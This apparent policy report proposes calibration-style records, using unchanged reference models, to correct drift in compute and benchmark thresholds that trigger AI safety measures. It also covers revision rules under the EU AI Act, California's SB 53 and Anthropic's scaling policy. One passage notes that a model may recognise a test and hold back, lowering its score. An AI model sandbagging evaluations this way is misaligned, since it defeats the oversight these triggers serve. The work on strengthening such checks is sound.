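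| Halving time | g | Gain after three years | Threshold with the original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 147 times | 6.8 × 10²³ |

The United States used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and California adopted the same number two years later. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, California's threshold was about eight times as permissive when it became law as the federal one had been in 2023.

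Researchers dispute whether there is a single g. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements from 2012 to 2023 in small models. Together with others from the literature, these explained less than a 100-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. They attributed most of the rest to improvements that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If they are right, g is well below the usual estimates for small models and higher at the scale where the legal thresholds apply. The table would then be a poor guide to small models, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would still drift.

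Both studies also measure progress in an earlier period, and research has sped up since. If r is the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute and q is the same measure for the compute multipliers, total growth is r + q. For total growth to double while r stays the same, the multipliers must grow at r + 2q, or 2 + r/q times their old rate. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times matches the case where compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. At Anthropic, a fixed compute threshold would then lose as much meaning in one year as it used to lose in 2.5 to 3 years.

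The direction of this drift depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks a dangerous level of capability, better methods always make it trip too late, and so do techniques that the count may miss, such as running a trained model for longer on each task. If it is only meant to identify the few leading developers, a fixed number catches more and more companies far behind the leaders as training runs grow. Better defences could also make a given capability less dangerous than when legislators chose the number, though nobody has a yearly rate for that.

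The first purpose applies to a pause trigger, so the drift acts as a bias, and a reactor engineer would subtract it in full instead of combining it with the random errors. The size of the correction is very uncertain because the gains in the table differ by a factor of about 25. But even at the slowest halving time, the threshold would have to fall to one-sixth of its original value after three years, and leaving it unchanged amounts to assuming that methods have not improved.

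## An as-found and as-left record for AI trigger metrics

A technician checks an instrument for drift by applying a known pressure to it. AI tests have no such known input, and the closest substitute is a model that nobody has changed. If evaluators score the same model under last year's method and this year's, any difference between the scores comes from the method or from chance.

Evaluators could therefore keep a calibration record for a trigger metric. When a developer or regulator sets the trigger, evaluators would choose several reference models to keep unchanged and score each one. These scores are the as-left values. After the test changes, or after a set time, they would score the same models under the current method to get the as-found values. Each model's observed drift is its as-found score minus its as-left score, and evaluators would analyse these differences much as plant engineers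 do. A technician can return a switch to its setpoint, but evaluators usually cannot undo the changes to a test, so they would restate the threshold on the new scale.

No published trigger policy appears to require such a record. The full scheme is new to this report, though researchers have published and tested several of its parts.

### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the nearest published proposal. It studsied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site kept serving some models whose versions never changed, and people cast about 1.26 million votes on pairs of them between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in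 all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. Changes in the prompts or the website did not explain the rise, and the same voters became harsher over time.

Chen and colleagues corrected each model's trend by estimating how the votes moved each month on pairs that did not include that model, then subtracting that movement. Across 18 frequently judged models, the average drift fell 86 percent, from +1.40 points a month to +0.19. Three models still drifted significantly upwards and one downwards, so a correction that works on average can be wrong for a particular model. The researchers recommend that evaluation platforms keep unchanged models in their comparisons for this purpose, but they do not apply the idea to triggers.

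Only the absolute verdicts drifted steadily. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about the same share of decisive votes. A trigger based on a new model beating a reference model by a stated margin might therefore drift less than one based on an approval rating, but it would saturate once new models won nearly every comparison.

### What the record has to contain

A product name is not enough to identify a reference model. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found ChatGPT's underlying model handled several kinds of task differently in June 2023 than in March. *The Moving Target* (2026), a small audit of open-source chat models, recommends recording the evaluation date and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's files. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that a model may not be the same system when another company hosts it,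 so the identifier has to cover the configuration too.

For each reading, the counterpart of a technician's data sheet would list:

- the model's hash and settings
- the version of the questions, with the model's answer to each
- the tools, time and computing budget the model had
- the grader, whether a program, a person or another AI model
- the number of runs and how much their scores varied

Evaluators can store an open model themselves, but they depend on the developer to do so for a closed one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) concludes that if a provider will not freeze a version or explain what changed, an evaluator should give only a narrower or conditional authorization. For a trigger, the equivalent would be a larger safety margin for that developer's models.

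Retiring old models when the test changes is the easiest way to lose the record. The Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) for an Android programming benchmark lists a move to a new testing framework on 8 July 2026. The benchmark's operators archived six models the same day, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If nobody ran those six under the new framework first, none of them has results from both frameworks.

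### An invented example with six models

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rule restricts development once a model scores 70 out of 100 on some test. Evaluators score six reference models when they set the trigger, and again a year later, after the test has changed:

| Reference model | As-left score | As-found score | Observed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.0 | 41.0 | +3.0 |
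| B | 44.0 | 48.5 | +4.5 |
| C | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 |
| D | 55.0 | 60.0 | +5.0 |
| E | 60.0 | 63.5 | +3.5 |
| F | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |

The mean drift is +3.7 points and the standard deviation is 1.08. The old threshold of 70 should therefore be equivalent to about 73.7 under the new method.

But the next model to approach the trigger may shift by less than the average. One that gained only 2 points, as model C did, would reach the old threshold at 72 and go on developing until 73.7. To guard against this, the evaluators can subtract the half-width of a 95/95 tolerance interval. The factor for six observations is about 4.41:

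70 + 3.7 − (4.41 × 1.08) ≈ 68.9

The restated threshold is lower than the original, although every reference model's score went up. That looks perverse, but it follows from the size of the sample. Six models say little about how much the drift varies, and the margin for that ignorance is larger than the drift itself. With the same mean and scatter, other treatments would give these thresholds:

| Treatment | Threshold |
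|---|---|
| Mean drift only, no margin | 73.7 |
| 30 reference models | 70.9 |
| 10 reference models | 70.0 |
| 6 models, one-sided factor (about 3.71) | 69.7 |
| 6 models, two-sided factor | 68.9 |
| 6 models that count as only 3 independent ones | 63.0 |

The one-sided factor is defensible because the trigger acts late only if the drift is unexpectedly small. The bottom row matters because models from one developer often share data and training methods, and may shift together as Monticello's switches did.

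Evaluators have an advantage over a plant because they can repeat a reading as often as their budget allows. Suppose the score of an unchanged model varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Measurement error in two single readings then contributes 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the observed drift's variance of 1.17, or 43 percent. Averaging four runs on each occasion would cut the standard deviation of the observed drift from 1.08 to about 0.89 and raise the threshold calculated with the two-sided factor from 68.9 to 69.7.

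### Why the score moved

Even 73.7 is the right threshold only if the whole increase in scores came from the test becoming easier. Suppose the evaluators run answers saved a year ago through the new grader, and the scores rise by 1.2 points on average. The grader has become more lenient, and the threshold should rise by 1.2 to compensate. But suppose the other 2.5 points come from better tools. Unlike a gauge, which doesn't affect the pressure in a reactor, tools affect what a model can do. People outside the test have them too, so an unchanged model can now do more of whatever the trigger was meant to catch. The threshold should then rise only to 71.2, before any margin.

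Better testing techniques raise the same problem. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Adding them would raise an unchanged model's score by revealing ability it already had. If a company raised its threshold by the same amount, the newly revealed ability would not bring the model any closer to the threshold.

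For tests graded by an AI model, *Who Drifted* (2026) makes the regrading check routine. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items reserved for this check. The current grader then rescores one of these items at regular intervals. Because the items never change, a shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels means that the grader has changed, not the system under test.

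### Reference models below the trigger

All six invented models score below 70. This is bound to happen at first, because a model above the threshold would already have set off the trigger. The evaluators have to extrapolate to higher scores, as Monticello's engineers extrapolated to 30 months.

In the example, a straight line fitted to the six drifts rises slightly with the as-left score and predicts a drift of +4.2 points at a score of 70, with a 95 percent confidence interval of +1.2 to +7.2. A logistic curve suggests a smaller shift, because the same change in difficulty moves a high score less than one near 50 percent. On that curve, the change that raises the average reference score from 51.7 to 55.3 raises a score of 70 only to 73.0. Six models are too few to determine whether the threshold should be 73.0, 73.7 or 74.2.

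As a partial remedy, evaluators can give a reference model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 30 percent chance on every task would score 76 percent with four independent attempts. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. A weak model with many attempts also doesn't fail the same tasks as a strong one, but the method still produces a reproducible score near the threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, evaluators can add it to the reference set, so later revisions will have a fixed point above it.

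### Linking tests through shared questions and models

The same models become too weak for the test when evaluators add harder questions. A reference model that fails every new question gives no information about how the scale has moved.

Educational testers handle this with item response theory, which places test-takers and questions on one scale. The logistic curve described in the previous section gives the chance of success from the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose both tests have a steepness of 1. Model X scores 50 percent on the old test and 27 percent on the new one, so the new test is one unit harder. Model Y has taken only the new test and scores 50 percent, so it is one unit above X and should score about 73 percent on the old test.

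Shared questions can link the scales of two tests, as a shared model can. If 40 questions appear in both tests, testers estimate the questions' difficulties separately in each test, then shift one scale by the average difference to match the other. The best questions for this are those that the reference models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. A comment on the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that the theory has a curve for this, which plots how precisely each question measures at each level of ability.

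*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) states that the method assumes a single underlying ability drives the answers and that, once that ability is taken into account, success on one question does not affect the chance of success on another. It warns that the second assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. For example, ten faults in one piece of software are not really ten independent questions, just as nine readings from one transmitter are not nine independent observations.

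Linking also lets evaluators replace reference models that have become too weak. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a bridge test for a related case, in which an AI agent updates itself and each update has to match a fixed reference. Before replacing the reference, evaluators compare the new one with the old one on the same metric, using fresh samples. Each replacement has a declared tolerance, and the total permitted decline from the original is the sum of the tolerances. Five replacements with a tolerance of 1 point each therefore allow a decline of 5 points. If the errors were random and independent, their combined size would be about 2.2 points, but adding the tolerances is safer when someone gains from pushing every replacement in the same direction.

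### Questions whose difficulty shifts

A total score can stay steady while individual questions become easier or harder. Educational testers call this differential item functioning, and look for it by comparing groups of equal ability. Suppose older models that solved 60 percent of the other questions solved question 17 in 40 percent of attempts, while newer models that also solve 60 percent of the others solve it in 90 percent. The answer may have leaked into the newer models' training data, or their developers may have trained them on similar problems.

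The check is simpler for an unchanged model, because its success rate on a question should stay the same apart from chance. A lasting change in that rate suggests that the grader, the tools or the test environment has changed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did something similar with whole benchmarks. They predicted each model's score from its general ability and examined the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted, and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different skills.

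Such comparisons work only if most of the test is sound. If every answer leaked at once, no question would stand out from the rest, and the check would fail, just as a comparison of three transmitters fails when all three have drifted by 3 percent.

As with outliers, evaluators should look for the cause of a flag and remove the question only if they can document one. But the flagged questions will usually be those that newer models solve surprisingly often, so each removal lowers those models' scores and delays the trigger. Evaluators should therefore rescore the reference models without the removed questions and recalculate the threshold.

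### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a working example of linking. Ho and colleagues built the first version from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations had a score. They fitted the same logistic curve, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

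This fit leaves the scale undetermined. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now fixes the scores of two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits the index periodically as results come in, and in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* one of its staff called keeping the two values fixed "the rough plan".

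The two pinned models cannot serve as reference models for detecting drift, because the fit forces their as-found values to equal their as-left values. If newly added benchmarks suited GPT-5 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the index would still hold the gap between them at 20 points and shrink every other distance to match. The change would show up in the other unchanged models. An archive of every refit would therefore provide a drift record, for example by showing how GPT-4's index changed from one fit to the next.

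The effect can be large enough to matter. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record index of 174, 24 points above GPT-5, the higher of the two pinned models. If a refit widened the underlying gap between the pinned models by 5 percent and left the distance from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 unchanged, the record would fall to 172.9. That 1.1-point drop equals about a month of progress at the recent pace.

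The exact version of a pinned model matters even more. Two dated versions were called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they differ by 0.16 units of capability in the paper by Ho and colleagues. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. With the paper's value for GPT-5 at its high setting, that rate equals about 13 index points a year if the June 2024 version is pinned at 130, and about 16 if the October version is.

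Scores on an index of this kind also depend on who fits it. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the method for internal use with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results link the internal and public data, so a score on one index is not directly equivalent to the same score on the other. A rule that included a score without specifying the index would be ambiguous.

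### A scale without a physical standard

A plant can trace its test gauges back to a national standard of pressure. The essay *General capability* argues that AI capability has no comparable unit. It likens the Epoch index to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of the intervals, so the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that the benchmarks depend on the models of the day. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which no single scale of difficulty can represent. Its version of the index uses four abilities instead of one.

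How much the choice of scale matters depends on the trigger. A trigger that acts at a fixed level only requires the metric to rank models correctly, because stretching or squeezing the scale moves the threshold along with the models and leaves the same models above it. A trigger that acts on the pace of progress, as Anthropic's does, also requires equal intervals, so that a one-point gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Compared with a fixed level, a growth rate is less affected by an error that multiplies every reading equally, but more affected by the choice of scale.

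The objection about multiple abilities is harder to answer. If a trigger concerns one danger, such as help with biological weapons, a general index could rise while that ability stayed flat, or the reverse. That trigger's threshold would need its own test and reference scores.

### Drift that unchanged models cannot reveal

At Monticello, the setpoint depended on the pressure at which the switch closes and the steam pressure that corresponds to 25 percent power. If the plant rebuilt its turbine, the second pressure could change, and calibrating the switch would not reveal it. Meaning drift is the same kind of change. For example, when a benchmark's answers leak, the observed drift of the older reference models stays at zero.

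Detecting meaning drift takes a second record that pairs each score with the outcome the trigger is about. For programming, evaluators could ask software maintainers to review fixes from each new leading model, as METR did, and record the share they would accept at each benchmark score. If models that score 70 produced acceptable fixes 40 percent of the time last year and 30 percent this year, the score may have come to mean less, or the reviewers may have become harsher, as Chen and colleagues found human judges do. To tell which, the evaluators would have to mix unlabelled fixes saved from a reference model into every round and measure the new models against those. For rare or catastrophic outcomes, nobody can collect such a record directly, and this is the largest gap in the analogy.

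Developers also train their models to do well on tests, a source of drift that pressure switches don't have. It doesn't affect reference models, because their training is over, so a useful sign of it is a growing gap between newer models' scores on public and private questions. Inflated scores set off a trigger early, which is cautious, but they also give developers a reason to argue that the threshold has lost its meaning and should be raised.

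A model that recognises a test and holds back is more dangerous, because its score comes out too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Older reference models may be unable to recognise tests, in which case their steady scores would be falsely reassuring. A wider margin is a poor defence because the error could be too large for it to cover, just as no reasonable drift allowance could cover a transmitter that had shifted by 18 percent of its span. Evaluators would need a separate check, such as comparing the model's test results with its work in ordinary use.

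### How often to revalidate

Plants set calibration intervals as lengths of time because instruments drift with time. Stored models, fixed questions and fixed grading programs do not, so measurement drift happens when somebody changes the questions, tools or grader. Evaluators should therefore run the reference models at every such change, before they retire the old version.

Regular checks still help catch unannounced changes. A company may update its AI grader without changing the grader's name, and human graders may become stricter. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, +1.40 points a month, a test that relied on people's approval would exceed a 5-point tolerance in less than four months. *The Moving Target* supports a new audit after each materially different release, but its sample was too small to establish a fixed interval in months for all models.

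Meaning drift probably depends more on how far the leading models have moved than on the date. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's figures from May, gives 15.5 points a year, compared with roughly 8 before 2024. A rule to revalidate after every 5 points of progress would require a check about every four months at 14 points a year, and every seven or eight months at 8. It would also have required a check as soon as Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in November 2026, which a yearly schedule would not have done.

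The pace also limits how long a benchmark or a reference model is useful. According to Epoch AI, a model has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems. At 14 points a year, the leading models would cross that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. If the present record holder scored 50 percent on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, GPT-5 would score under 1 percent. A reference set needs at least one new member a year to stay in range, and each addition needs a bridge test.

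Anthropic's experience shows the pressure to lengthen the interval between evaluations. Its first policy required them every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason is fair, but the log contains no estimate of how far models might advance in the extra time, which the NRC would have asked a plant for first. The change doubles the unobserved progress, from 2 index points to 4 at a rate of 8 points a year, and from 3.5 to 7 at 14 points a year. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), partly solves this by tying some checks to events. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

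### Who may move the threshold

Any threshold on a drifting scale needs revision, and anyone allowed to revise it can also loosen it. The laws already provide for revision, but neither of the two main ones requires evidence that the new threshold means the same as the old one.

In the European Union, the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, with the text as of July 2026, the Commission is to amend the thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware are listed as example reasons. The Commission could lower the number to allow for better algorithms, or raise it to keep the rule to the leading models. The same article lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators,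 which would introduce measurement drift.

California's purpose is clearer. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains the concern that more developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing grows. That concern favours raising the threshold, even as models below it become more capable. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The department can only recommend changes, in a report to the legislature, which makes it difficult to loosen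 the definition unnoticed.

SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The justification does not have to include measurements.

Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each version with a list of differences, but no outside body has to agree to the changes. Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken its safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That pledge covers the goals in its safety roadmap and does not mention the capability thresholds.

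Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant capabilities, and Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. However, the trigger would have been met much earlier under the productivity reading, because by Cotra's estimate doubling progress takes far more than a doubling of research labour. Anthropic may well have meant capabilities all along, but outsiders had no worked example to check this against, such as a list of past periods that would or would not have met the threshold.

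Judgment can also make a trigger act sooner. The current text lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared it met on 10 November 2026, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A fixed benchmark score could not have taken expected progress into account, but outsiders cannot reproduce the company's decision.

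There is also a case for letting companies loosen thresholds openly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is on balance better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. This is a sensible defence of loosening a threshold openly, but not of presenting the change as a technical correction. An as-found and as-left record would help to tell the two apart. If the reference models' scores shifted by 3.7 points and the company raised its threshold by 10, the other 6.3 points are a policy decision and need their own justification.

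Two rules would make the difference harder to obscure. First, whenever the test method changes, evaluators could run both versions for a time and treat the trigger as met if a model crosses either threshold. Second, a company could raise its threshold by no more than the measured drift minus the tolerance margin. In the invented example, the second rule would permit no increase, because the margin for six models is larger than the drift. A company that wanted the higher threshold would have to keep more reference models and test them more often, much as a nuclear plant that wants a longer calibration interval has to produce the records to support it.
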